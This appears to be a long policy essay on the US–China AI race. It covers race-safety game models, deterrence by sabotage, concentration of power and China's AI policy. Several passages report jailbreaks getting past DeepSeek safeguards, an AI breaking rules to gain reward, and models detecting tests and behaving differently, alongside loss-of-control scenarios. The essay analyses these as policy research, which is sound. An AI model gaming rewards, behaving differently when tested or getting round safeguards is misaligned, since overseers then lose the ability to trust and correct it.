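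The model's Nash equilibrium is the set of choices from which no team gains by departing alone. Suppose everyone knows everyone's capability, and the best team is ahead of the second by Δ. The second team can win only by setting its safety level more than Δ below the leader's level, s, so winning is worth slightly less than s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The second team therefore has no reason to reduce its safety enough to win as long as s is no greater than Δ/e. The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing, so it chooses Δ/e, or full safety if Δ is at least e.

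This supports Anthropic's claim about close races, because a leader twice as far ahead can be twice as safe, up to the maximum. But halving the enmity between the teams has the same effect, so better relations could replace part of the lead.

The number of teams also affects safety. If none of the n teams knows any team's capability, even its own, each chooses a safety level of μ/(ne), again capped at 1. Adding teams lowers safety because each has a smaller chance of winning and so less to lose by taking risks. When every team knows all the capabilities, adding teams also increases the danger, because the top two are then usually closer in capability. More teams can reduce the danger only when each knows just its own capability and enmity is low, because a larger field is likely to have a more capable winner.

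Knowing more about rivals also makes the race more dangerous. With two teams, μ = 1 and complete enmity, the chance of disaster is 50 percent if no team knows any capabilities, including its own, and averages about 67 percent if every team knows them all. With five teams, the figures are 80 and 83 percent. Published rankings that show a close race could therefore encourage recklessness.

The model assumes a single finish line, which Anthropic says does not exist. It also gives teams no option to pause. A newer model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute includes that option, according to *Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express. It has two players and four parameters: the gap between the players, the size of the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control of AI, and doubt about whether the prize exists.

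In one outcome, the leader pauses and the laggard sprints to catch up, as Amodei fears China would. The laggard stops sprinting when it comes to see a catastrophe as worse than it had thought, and cutting its chip supply doesn't change that view. The newspaper therefore criticises Amodei for spending three paragraphs on chips and only one sentence on sharing incident data with Beijing. Cutting the laggard's chip supply could still increase the leader's edge, and in the 2013 model that edge makes caution possible.

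### Whether Chinese laboratories are less careful

A US lead would do less for safety if Chinese laboratories were as careful as American ones, though it might still matter politically. The best-known evidence that they are less careful comes from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tested three DeepSeek models in 2025 (Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025)).

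The most secure of the three, R1-0528, answered 94 percent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, a trick for getting round a model's safeguards, compared with 8 percent for American models, according to NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI. The testers ran downloaded copies rather than DeepSeek's own service, as TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* notes, so the results leave out any filters that DeepSeek adds for its customers. The test is still fair for an open-weight model, because criminals can download the model too.

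Anthropic also cites a 2025 count in which only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results, and none had published results on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. The count is a better measure of openness than of attention to safety, since a laboratory can run tests without publishing the results. CAISI later noted in its assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 that the developer had reported no results on the security of its agents.

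More recently, *Security Stress Test* found that DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused every harmful request made directly, but that low-skilled attackers could bypass its safeguards almost every time. DeepSeek has evidently trained its models to refuse harmful requests but done little to make them resist attacks.

These tests mostly measure how easily people can misuse a model. They provide much less evidence about whether a laboratory can keep control of its own systems, which is a large part of what Amodei wants time to work on. The incident that helped change his mind happened at OpenAI, an American company, and he acknowledges similar but less severe ones at Anthropic. The evidence that Chinese laboratories are less careful is therefore fairly strong on misuse but weak on loss of control.

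### How large a lead is enough

On a visit to Washington, Qian kept hearing that the United States should get further ahead so it could be comfortable with pacing. She asked, "How far ahead is far ahead?" and nobody gave her a clear answer. In a December 2026 article, she argues that no lead will ever seem large enough, because the people judging it consider more than the gap between models.

They also point to China's engineers, electricity, data and success in putting AI to use. Qian thinks they often mistake plans for achievements and resources for capabilities. For example, China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and power can't replace missing chips. Of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025, though people cite well-known researchers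 who have returned to China. Qian warns that if people count every Chinese strength against the American lead, "get ahead first" becomes a permanent argument against regulating the speed of AI development.

A country could widen its lead by letting AI speed up AI development, which Amodei wants to restrain. But doing so could create the danger that the lead was supposed to give it time to address.

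The best reply is ChinaTalk's argument that because Chinese laboratories depend partly on American progress, slowing down would shrink the lead less than people assume, and the United States could probably regulate without first reaching an agreement with China. Mowshowitz and Amodei both think the current lead already leaves room for reasonable precautions. Anthropic has acted on that view, although six weeks is less than a quarter of even a six-month lead.

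Anyone who decides how much time safety work needs and how small a final margin is acceptable can answer Qian's question by adding the two. With a final margin of six months, a year of extra time would require an 18-month lead, and three extra months would require a nine-month lead. Amodei has named the time he wants, but asking for a lead "as large as possible" doesn't specify how large is enough. Qian's objection will stand until a government or company commits to a figure.

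### Rivalry among American companies

A national lead over China doesn't protect a company that slows down from being overtaken by its American competitors. Freedom Bunker reported that Amodei called his six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. If a company three months ahead of its nearest American competitor worked at half pace for six months, it would lose its lead, however far behind China was. Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, shortly before Amodei announced his delay.

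In the 2013 model, Δ is then the gap between Anthropic and Google or OpenAI, and widening the gap with China does not change it. Companies may mind losing to each other less than they would mind losing to the Party, which would lower e, but a company that loses the race can still lose customers and investors.

AI labs could agree to slow down together, and the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind endorsed Amodei's essay within 48 hours, according to The New Indian Express. But such an agreement among competitors may break antitrust law. *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts* (Seul, Kully and Serafino, 2026) is a guide to reducing that risk. Amodei concedes that some kinds of coordination will need government support.

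A law that applied to every American developer, such as his proposed waiting period, would avoid both problems. No company would lose ground to another by obeying it, and the delay could again last as long as the US lead over China. Trump has shown little interest in such a law. The newspaper reported that he called fear of AI a "hoax" within 72 hours of Amodei's September essay.

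## The case against racing

Amodei wants the United States to keep its lead over China and use part of that lead to work on safety. Other critics argue that racing to build the most powerful AI would endanger the United States even if it won. A rival might attack before the AI was finished, or the country might lose control of it. If the country kept control, the few people in charge of the AI would have little need for anyone else's consent.

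Most of this case comes from three papers. Katzke and Futerman (2024) wrote *The Manhattan Trap* in response to the Commission's call for a Manhattan Project, which had appeared a month earlier. Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum followed with *Against racing to AGI* in 2025. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) wrote the most recent paper, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, mainly for scholars of international relations.

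### What the critics accept

The critics argue largely from their opponents' premises. Katzke and Futerman assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and care above all about survival. They don't try to prove either assumption, but argue that anyone who wants to race has to believe both and should therefore be afraid of racing.

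AI would give a country a decisive military advantage only if it improved military power in a sudden leap and also defeated nuclear deterrence, the threat that a major attack will bring nuclear retaliation. Rivals could match a gradual improvement or interfere with it.

This section uses Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's narrow definition of "racing," which is letting the goal of reaching AGI first drive most decisions about frontier AI. A government that races avoids rules that would slow its own developers, and it tries to slow its competitors. Aschenbrenner and the Commission clearly recommend racing, but people who mainly want American companies to win customers abroad do not. Katzke and Futerman say the United States could pursue a general technological advantage without racing to superintelligence.

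Anthropic supports slowing American development when safety requires it, but it also supports restricting China's access to chips to widen the American lead. Planners in Beijing might see little difference between that position and racing.

### Why a rival might strike first

In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes for its own safety make a rival less safe and prompt it to respond in kind. If the United States starts a huge computing project because it fears a Chinese superintelligence, Beijing can't be sure that Washington will use the result only for defence. It therefore starts its own project or looks for a way to stop the American one. American writers have given Beijing reasons to worry. Katzke and Futerman point to a 2024 essay in which Amodei hoped that democracies could use AI to gain "robust military superiority" and an "eternal 1991".

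Nuclear weapons currently limit how far the United States and China would go against each other. The United States might win an all-out war with China, but it would not accept the loss of a major city to do so. This restraint depends on each side keeping some weapons that would survive a surprise attack. The United States and the Soviet Union recognised this in a 1990 joint statement that gave priority to weapons a first strike could not reliably destroy.

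A superintelligence that could find every submarine or shoot down every missile would end that protection, perhaps for good. A state that expected to lose its deterrent would have a reason to act while its weapons still worked. It could stop short of nuclear war and use cyberattacks or conventional missiles against data centres and chip factories, hoping that the United States would limit its response too. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about an AI race in which the countries that were behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict.

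They see only three ways for an American project to avoid a serious risk of this:

- China might not understand what superintelligence could do. But then it would not be racing, and the United States would have no race to win.
- The United States might keep its progress secret. That would be difficult, because China could watch its energy use, construction, supply chains and researchers.
- China might expect to win. But that requires a very close race, which would leave the United States no time to spare for safety.

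Better security against theft doesn't solve the problem. If Chinese spies can steal American models, China keeps pace and the United States gains little from its effort, but security good enough to stop them gives China a stronger reason to attack.

This argument depends on China's leaders becoming convinced in time, which Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt. Superintelligence is still theoretical, and politicians may dismiss it as science fiction. An attack might not end the American programme. A government also seems unlikely to risk nuclear war to stop research that looks harmless.

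However, the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962. Rendall and colleagues think a preventive attack would be especially likely if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. Amodei's public statements that AI is now helping to build its successors are the kind of evidence a Chinese planner would look for, although they fall well short of proof.

An AI race could also lead to war even if neither side built superintelligence or overcame the other's nuclear deterrent. Governments can count missiles and aircraft, but they can't easily measure a rival's AI, so each side might believe it was ahead. One side might enter a crisis without knowing that hackers had already broken into its systems. Faster military AI would also leave leaders less time to decide, and a country falling behind might let machines make some launch decisions. The Soviet Union set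 a precedent with its "dead hand" system. Taiwan increases all these risks because it produces a large share of the world's advanced chips and the two powers already disagree about its status.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

If rivals are likely to sabotage each other's AI projects anyway, the threat of sabotage might prevent a race. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls this proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, any state that made an aggressive bid to dominate AI alone could expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeded, so it would gain nothing by trying.

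The sabotage could escalate in stages. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists cyberattacks and model poisoning (secretly corrupting a model), and then, in extreme cases, the destruction of data centres or chip supply chains. It also says that stability requires each side to be able to see enough of what the other is building and to be able to sabotage it. Governments could improve both abilities.

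MAIM demands more judgement than nuclear deterrence. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate for an attack that has already begun, so it needs to detect missiles in flight. Under MAIM, a government has to judge how far a research project has progressed and stop it before it finishes. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, compares the scheme with a 2023 proposal by Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which countries that had agreed to a moratorium would be willing to bomb a data centre that violated it. Both plans rely on much the same assumption, that outsiders can recognise a dangerous level of progress and interrupt it in time.

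Several other criticisms concern what happens when that assumption fails:

- **Sabotage may stop working.** Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect large AI projects to become harder to hack, partly because AI can fix the flaws in their software. If only missiles could stop a project, a government that wrongly suspected a data centre might start a war.
- **The targets may disappear.** As algorithms and chips improve, developers may be able to build dangerous systems without giant data centres. MAIM could then delay superintelligence but not prevent it.
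- **Leaders may not understand the threat.** MAIM deters only people who already believe that others will sabotage them. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, warn that AI could cause confrontations worse than the Cuban crisis, with far less clarity about the rules.

A forum essay, *the jackpot jinx or why superintelligence strategy is wrong*, goes further and argues that MAIM has no Nash equilibrium. That is too strong as a general claim, because if sabotage were reliable and easy, a bid for dominance would gain nothing and both sides would do best to refrain. Deterrence would break down, though, if sabotage failed so often that a bid might be worth the risk.

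In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) respond to the critics by arguing that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned its lead into an insurmountable advantage, so the threat of sabotage will exist whether or not anyone designs a system around it. They argue that the right stabilising measures could make that threat less dangerous.

This is a good reply, but deterrence can hold only as long as frontier AI needs large, visible data centres, each side can disrupt the other's without using missiles, and both know what would provoke an attack. Even then, it may last only a few years. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't reject deterrence, because a race could also end in nuclear escalation and they can't say which danger is greater.

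However, MAIM does little to support a race for dominance, because it keeps the peace only if the United States also stops trying to reach superintelligence alone.

### How haste weakens control

A country might avoid war and still lose control of its AI, leaving people unable to stop or correct a system that behaved in ways they did not intend. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely this is, but they argue that it would be both more likely and more harmful if the assumption behind racing is correct. A system that could defeat the world's strongest armed forces could also defeat those of the country that built it. For a country to gain such an advantage before others could respond, its AI would have to improve extremely fast, perhaps by doing its own research. Safety methods that worked on one generation might then fail on the next, with little time to develop new ones.

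Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum explain the effect of haste with a simple model by the researcher Joe Carlsmith. In the model, a developer's "safety range" extends up to the most capable AI it can handle safely, and its "capability frontier" is the most capable AI it has built or released so far. Development is safe while the frontier stays within the safety range. Safety research extends the range, and testing shows how close the frontier is to the range's limit. If the frontier is about to pass that limit, the developer has to stop.

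A racing developer has strong reasons not to stop even when a safety test goes badly, so its tests lose much of their value. Racing also leaves less time for safety research. If a new generation of models normally arrives every six months and a race doubles the pace, researchers have only three months to study each generation before a more capable one replaces it. A race would also draw staff and computing power away from safety work.

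Faster progress does have one advantage for safety. Researchers learn more from powerful models than from weak ones, as Amodei argues, and AI may eventually do much of the safety research itself. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that this reduces the benefit of going slowly. But they list other dangers that research on AI behaviour can't remove:

- A group that controls obedient AI might use it to seize power.
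- Rapid changes might weaken institutions until they collapse.
- Competition might push people to hand over one decision after another to AI until they no longer govern themselves.

Societies deal with such problems through laws, negotiations and new customs, and a better model doesn't make a legislature deliberate faster.

There is already some evidence that developers struggle to control their systems. Rendall and colleagues cite the Hugging Face incident as a case of AI knowingly breaking rules in pursuit of a reward, the signal that developers use to train it. They also note that frontier models can often detect when they are being tested and sometimes behave differently as a result, so testers need more time and care to learn the same amount. This makes the case against shortening tests stronger than it was in 2024, though it doesn't show that a superintelligence would turn on people.

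### Whether fewer rules make a country safer

The AI Action Plan treats regulation mainly as something that slows American companies down. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, argues that removing regulation would directly harm national security. He calls the opposing view the "Regulation Sacrifice". Its supporters are betting that a country can win first and fix any problems later. He says the bet succeeds only if the lead lasts, rules slow developers enough to matter, and arriving first adds more security than hasty deployment takes away.

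On the first point, he argues that Chinese models catch up too quickly for a lead to be worth permanent risks. On the second, he cites two other industries. In Britain, a scheme that let financial firms test products under a regulator's supervision cut the average time for authorisation by 40 percent. In the United States, the median review time for new drugs fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9 after Congress reformed the process.

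These cases show that a regulator can work faster than it used to, but not that regulated companies move faster than unregulated ones. Abiri's evidence from China suggests the opposite. A mandatory security review held up Baidu's chatbot ERNIE Bot for about six months, which would use up most of ChinaTalk's estimate of the US lead. But he adds that most leading Chinese models later passed within weeks, once the paperwork was standard. A well-designed rule might therefore delay American developers by only weeks. The Chinese review also undermines the claim that only American companies would face such delays.

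Abiri is more convincing on his third point. Many foreign attacks that use AI reach Americans through companies in the United States, so rules for those companies are part of the country's defences. In May 2023, for example, a fake picture of an explosion near the Pentagon briefly pushed down share prices. Abiri recommends labels that record where an image came from, disclosure of how social media platforms promote content, and legal liability for platforms that ignore foreseeable harm. He also wants experts to test models before release and suppliers to screen DNA orders, to guard against biological weapons. If the United States drops such safeguards to get ahead, it becomes easier to attack with AI that its rivals will soon have too.

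American law can't control everyone who downloads a Chinese open-weight model. But a DNA supplier in the United States can refuse a dangerous order no matter which model helped write it, so rules that protect likely targets can work even when rules for developers don't.

Abiri's argument counts against deregulating to win the race, but only partly against trying to win it. A government could accept the whole argument and still try to stay ahead by building power stations and restricting China's access to chips.

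### If only one side holds back

Supporters of racing respond to these warnings that if the United States holds back and China doesn't, Americans face most of the same dangers and China gets the advantages of winning. They see the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither raced.

The critics challenge this with small payoff tables, in which a higher number means a better result for the country making the choice. The numbers are only illustrative, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum advise readers to look mainly at their order.

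| Version of the race | Both hold back | Race alone | Hold back alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters' view, according to Dung | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| After counting the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| After doubting that the winner could dominate | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Katzke and Futerman | 10 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

In the third row, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. This is true only of strict dominance, since racing is still better if the other side races and just as good as restraint if the other side holds back. A country with these payoffs would therefore race unless it was certain that its rival would not.

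Their case depends on two further claims. The first is that cooperation would bring benefits of its own, such as shared safety research. If this raised the payoff for mutual restraint from 3 to 4, and if the sizes of these numbers were realistic, a country should hold back whenever it thought its rival was more likely than not to do the same. The second is that a country's choice affects its rival's. An American race would persuade China that it had to race too, while American restraint, backed by deterrence or an agreement, would make a Chinese race less likely.

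Katzke and Futerman think the dangers are so great that even racing while the other side holds back is much worse than mutual restraint. They call this a trust dilemma, in which each side wants to hold back if it believes the other will. Let p be the chance that the other side holds back. With their numbers, holding back is worth 10p on average and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Holding back is better whenever p is more than one in nine. The threshold depends on how much worse a race is than mutual restraint, but it is always below certainty, so an agreement could be worthwhile even with imperfect inspections. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, argue similarly that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

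Yet Katzke and Futerman give an example in which racing is rational. Suppose the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance that China will build it if the United States does not. If the US government considers both outcomes equally bad and cares only about national survival, it will take the smaller risk and build superintelligence.

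Different estimates would change the decision in this example. If American restraint reduced the chance of a Chinese superintelligence from 20 percent to 5 percent, the United States would be safer holding back. It would also be safer holding back if the chance of losing control were 30 percent, even if the chance of a Chinese superintelligence stayed at 20 percent.

The objection that US restraint would let China win succeeds if China would race whatever the United States did, the winner could dominate the loser, and the danger of losing control of AI was smaller than the danger of losing the race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum decline to say what a country should do if it were certain that its rival would race no matter what, and they call such certainty unrealistic. The objection is weaker if China is still deciding how hard to compete, which is a separate question.

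Some useful measures don't depend on trust. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that help prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues argue that countries have the same reason to share methods for controlling AI, because no country benefits when its rival loses control. Washington could do this while keeping its lead, provided the methods did not also make Chinese AI more capable.

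### Unchecked power at home

Katzke and Futerman argue that winning the race could end American democracy even if the United States avoids a war and keeps its AI under control. If superintelligence could defeat foreign armies, the people who controlled it would have the same advantage over everyone else in the United States. They might be the leaders of one company, the head of a government project or part of the national security establishment.

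Aschenbrenner warns about dictators with perfectly obedient robots, and his reasoning applies outside China too. A small group with sufficiently capable AI could attempt a coup with far less help from soldiers, police and officials. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite work by Tom Davidson and colleagues on how a small group might use AI to take over, and also ask whether MAIM could concentrate power further.

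Racing adds to the danger because it requires speed and secrecy. To keep spies out, a project might cut its computers off from outside networks, watch its staff closely and put its work under one authority. These measures would also make it harder for Congress, judges and reporters to learn what the project was doing. Katzke and Futerman doubt that a system built this way would leave democracy intact.

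The usual response is that American power differs in kind from the Party's. Americans can vote a president out, courts can rule against the government, and journalists can publish what officials want to hide. Katzke and Futerman themselves agree that a US-led world would be better than one led by China or Russia, as long as the United States stayed democratic.

This response largely succeeds for current AI. Officials and companies still need many people to carry out their plans, and those people can resign, leak documents or go to courts that, unlike China's, do not answer to the Party.

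The response becomes weaker as AI replaces the people who could refuse illegal orders. A court ruling restrains a president partly because officials and soldiers obey it. If AI did their work, the ruling would restrain the president only if the AI obeyed it. Katzke and Futerman want such systems to follow moral or constitutional principles that override their operators' orders, just as soldiers should refuse illegal commands. The American system would remain different in kind if developers could build AI that reliably did this, no single office controlled it, and outsiders could verify both conditions.

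Current arrangements fall well short of that. In September 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the law firm Arnold & Porter describes as a set of voluntary commitments. On 3 December the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the auditor deadline.

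Outside auditors could make it harder for a few people inside a company to misuse its models. But the commitments are voluntary, and auditing the companies does little to restrain a president or an agency that uses their AI. Critics who fear a coup from within the government would need more, such as a law giving Congress and the courts access to the systems.

American checks and balances also protect people in other countries much less. If the United States gained a decisive advantage over China, it would have one over Japan and France too, whose citizens can't vote in American elections. According to Abiri, Washington is already pressing allies to loosen their AI rules.

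Allies that rely on American chips and models have reason to worry that Washington could cut off their access during a dispute. A company can also decide who gets a model first, as Anthropic did when it gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners. An ally might still prefer depending on the United States to depending on China, since American courts and newspapers can expose abuses that the Party would conceal. But to be secure, it would need guarantees of access that a new president could not easily withdraw, or enough computing power and capable models of its own to manage without American technology.

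## The case that China is running a different race

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn the United States against racing China to AGI, but they don't think such a race has begun. Several China specialists go further and argue that Americans have misread Beijing's goals. In their view, China's leaders want to use AI in factories, hospitals and government offices, and are not trying to build a superhuman intelligence before the United States does.

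### What the critics think China wants

Chan told Congress in April that China was running several AI races at once. One is for efficiency. Chinese laboratories save computing power by designing models that use only part of their network for each piece of text and by storing the models' numbers less precisely. Another is for users. On Hugging Face, people have now downloaded Chinese models more often than American ones, and Airbnb's customer service agent relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen. China is also racing to put AI into machines. The robot maker Unitree says it built more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025.

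In his 2025 paper *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, concludes that the story of China racing the United States to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall and colleagues quote this passage.

He and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, wrote in The Wire China in 2025 that most of China's influential policy advisers did not expect AGI soon and doubted that current methods would be enough to reach it. They saw no sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project for AGI. They argued that American companies were racing each other and using the threat of Chinese AGI to justify the race.

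*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes Ó hÉigeartaigh as finding it plausible that AI could one day let the leader in an AI race keep its advantage indefinitely, but he doubts that China is pursuing that kind of advantage.

*How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, by Yi-Ling Liu in Transformer, traces the race story back to 2017, the year of China's national AI plan. That year Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later decided that Altman's claim was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that restricting facial recognition could leave American companies behind Chinese ones. In 2024 a website funded by Andreessen's firm claimed that a California bill on AI safety testing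 would "let China take the lead on AI".

These examples show that companies found the story useful, which doesn't make it false. Liu and Ó hÉigeartaigh's agreement is not independent confirmation, because Liu based her article on a paper they wrote with two others. Chinese plans and spending are better evidence of China's aims.

### Beijing's official position

Xi (2026) gave a broad account of the government's position in his speech to the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July, officially published as *Full text*. He said AI development "should not be a solo performance by a single country". He called for open-source technology, a leading role for the United Nations and help for developing countries. He also wanted laws, monitoring and emergency response systems to keep AI "always under human control".

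Xi objected to "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, which looks like a reference to American technology controls, though he did not name the United States there. He promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years and a Chinese weather warning system for 30 countries. He also said China would work with six regional groups, including the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, to set up centres for applying AI.

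The day before the speech, 29 countries signed an agreement to create the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), based in Shanghai. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists Russia, Pakistan and Indonesia among the founders. KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* reported that UN Secretary-General António Guterres called WAICO a "natural development" of an initiative Xi had proposed in 2023. Most countries were not founders, but for those that were, an organisation based in Shanghai could give China more influence over technical standards and rules.

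Foreign ministry spokespeople have applied the same position to American policy:

- **5 June 2026.** Asked about the global AI race, Mao Ning said that major countries should not own AI and that rivalry should not dominate it (Xinhua's *AI not owned by major countries, still less dominated by contest* (2026)).
- **19 August 2026.** Reporters asked Lin Jian about a planned US letter warning partner countries against joining initiatives that Washington considered incompatible with its own. He replied that China "firmly opposes forcing countries to take sides", according to Sajid (2026), in *China says nations free to choose AI models*.
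- **16 November 2026.** The United States and nine other countries had just signed a declaration on AI. Mao said nobody should draw ideological lines or form closed, exclusive circles, as the Chinese news outlet 界面 reported in *外交部：各方应携手促进人工智能发展和治理，不应当搞封闭排他小圈子* (2026).

Victor Gao made his remarks about AI dominance and rare earths at a conference in Malaysia, and they are not official statements. ChinaTechNews' *AI becomes the new arms race* (2026) nevertheless ran them under the headline "China warns US". His opposition to dominance matches the official line, but his remarks alone don't show that the warning about rare earths is government policy.

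Even the official statements are weak evidence of what China would do with a lead. A country that is behind has good reasons to oppose dominance and ask others to share their technology, whatever it plans to do later. China's planners use more competitive language in documents that guide its own officials. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of expert comments on the new Five-Year Plan, the economist Martin Chorzempa points out that the plan includes language about winning the "strategic initiative" in "fierce international competition". He sees striking similarities with the American AI Action Plan.

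### AI Plus and the Five-Year Plan

The critics' best evidence is the AI Plus policy. In *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), the State Council, China's central government, tells ministries and local governments to spread AI through six fields: science, industry, consumption, public welfare, governance and international cooperation. It wants AI used for tasks ranging from crop breeding to care for the elderly.

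Its main numerical targets are for the use of AI. The "penetration rate" of new smart devices and AI agents should exceed 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030, and China should be a "smart society" by 2035. The targets don't specify whether the percentages refer to people, companies or devices, so officials will have some freedom to decide whether they have met them. Before Xi's speech, Chinese sources put AI adoption in major industries above 80 percent, according to The Nation Thailand's *Xi unveils four-pillar global AI governance plan*. That is a different measure, so it doesn't show that China has already met its 2027 target.

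As Liu notes, the policy does not mention AGI or superintelligence. But it calls for basic research, several technical approaches to AI and breakthroughs in very large computing clusters. Those would help a country pursuing either AGI or better factory software.

The Five-Year Plan adopted in March 2026 is more ambiguous. It mentions AI 52 times, up from six in the previous plan. In one clause, planners say they will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls the plan the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI.

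People disagree about how to translate the Chinese term 通用人工智能. The online post *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* treated it as AGI in the American sense, but noted that the plan gave the subject less than half a sentence in 140 pages. A commenter preferred "general-purpose artificial intelligence" and said the term had been in Chinese AI plans since 2017. Another reply stressed that the 2017 document was not a Five-Year Plan, and that Five-Year Plans matter more because their priorities usually affect officials' promotions.

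In either translation, "explore" is a weaker commitment than the adoption targets, which have deadlines. A local official who wanted to please Beijing would respond to these documents by putting AI to use, and would find little in them about building a superintelligence.

### Small budgets and large ambitions

Chinese spending also looks too small for an all-out race. Z.ai (Zhipu AI) raised about $2 billion from investors and its stock market listing, while Microsoft alone has invested $13 billion in OpenAI, according to Transformer. Liu adds that the Chinese government has made no concerted move to centralise computing power, which she considers necessary for a serious state effort to build AGI.

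However, Chinese laboratories' small budgets may reflect their constraints more than their goals. Chan himself says that they concentrate on efficiency "largely out of necessity", because they lack advanced chips and capital. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Liu that betting everything on computing power would make little sense for them. That might change if chips became plentiful.

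The government has shown that it can mount a crash programme when it considers one necessary. Chan describes China's effort to make its own chips as "Manhattan Project-like". As far as outsiders can tell, Beijing has chosen not to do the same for AGI, but anyone who later wanted to build AGI in China would need those chips.

The evidence on the other side comes mostly from companies. The heads of DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. Alibaba's chief executive has called it the company's primary objective, according to a Bloomberg headline that Amadori and colleagues cite. Such statements may help attract investors and engineers, as they do in the United States. Still, at least some people in China are pursuing AGI.

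Some Chinese scientists also have a different idea of how to reach AGI. Zhu Songchun, who runs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award in computer science, believe that true AGI needs a body and must interact with the physical world. If they are right, the robots that Chan puts in a separate race could be a step towards AGI.

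The companies' ambitions could also influence the state. Ben Murphy, who translates Chinese policy documents and contributed to the DigiChina collection, says the Five-Year Plan gives leading companies more say in national technology decisions and more freedom to choose technical approaches on state-funded projects. A laboratory with an impressive result might therefore persuade officials to support its goal.

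Chinese leaders also spoke more seriously about advanced AI in 2026. In his July speech, Xi asked how people should "get along with thinking machines" and how to ensure security when algorithms take part in decisions. In November he and Trump discussed keeping humans in control of military AI. Officials had already begun to prepare for serious risks in 2025 by supporting a new national AI safety association, which proposed international work to prevent such risks.

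We can't tell from greater concern about risk whether China will join a race. Officials who believe that AI could escape human control must also believe that it could become very powerful, and they might respond with caution, ambition or both.

Experts also disagree about how different China's leaders think AI is from earlier technologies. China's main economic planning agency has compared it to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, and Xi made the same comparison in July. The comparison suggests that they see AI as a technology many countries can use, with no single winner. But *China's next five-year bet on AI*, by Arcesati for the German research institute MERICS, says Beijing regards AI as unlike any other general-purpose technology.

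The public evidence so far mostly supports Chan and Ó hÉigeartaigh's view of the Chinese state. The government has a large and specific programme to spread AI, but no visible programme to reach AGI first. There is much weaker evidence that China's leaders have ruled AGI out, or that they would ignore it if current methods seemed likely to work. The judgement about Chinese policy advisers is from 2025, and progress since then may have changed their minds.

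### Whether US policy could start a race

Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel compelled to race if the story of an AI race becomes widely accepted. Liu says the story could be a self-fulfilling prophecy. Paul Triolo, a technology analyst, argues in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* that treating AI as a contest only one side can win increases the risk of conflict, perhaps over Taiwan.

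China's chip programme is the best precedent for this fear. Beijing wanted a leading chip industry long before Washington restricted exports, and it set ambitious goals in 2014. But Chan says that restrictions under the first Trump administration and then the Biden administration sent "shockwaves" through the party-state and greatly intensified the effort. Triolo sees a similar change in the Five-Year Plans. The plan written before the main chip controls treated AI and semiconductors as part of ordinary modernisation, while the new one emphasises secure control of critical technologies.

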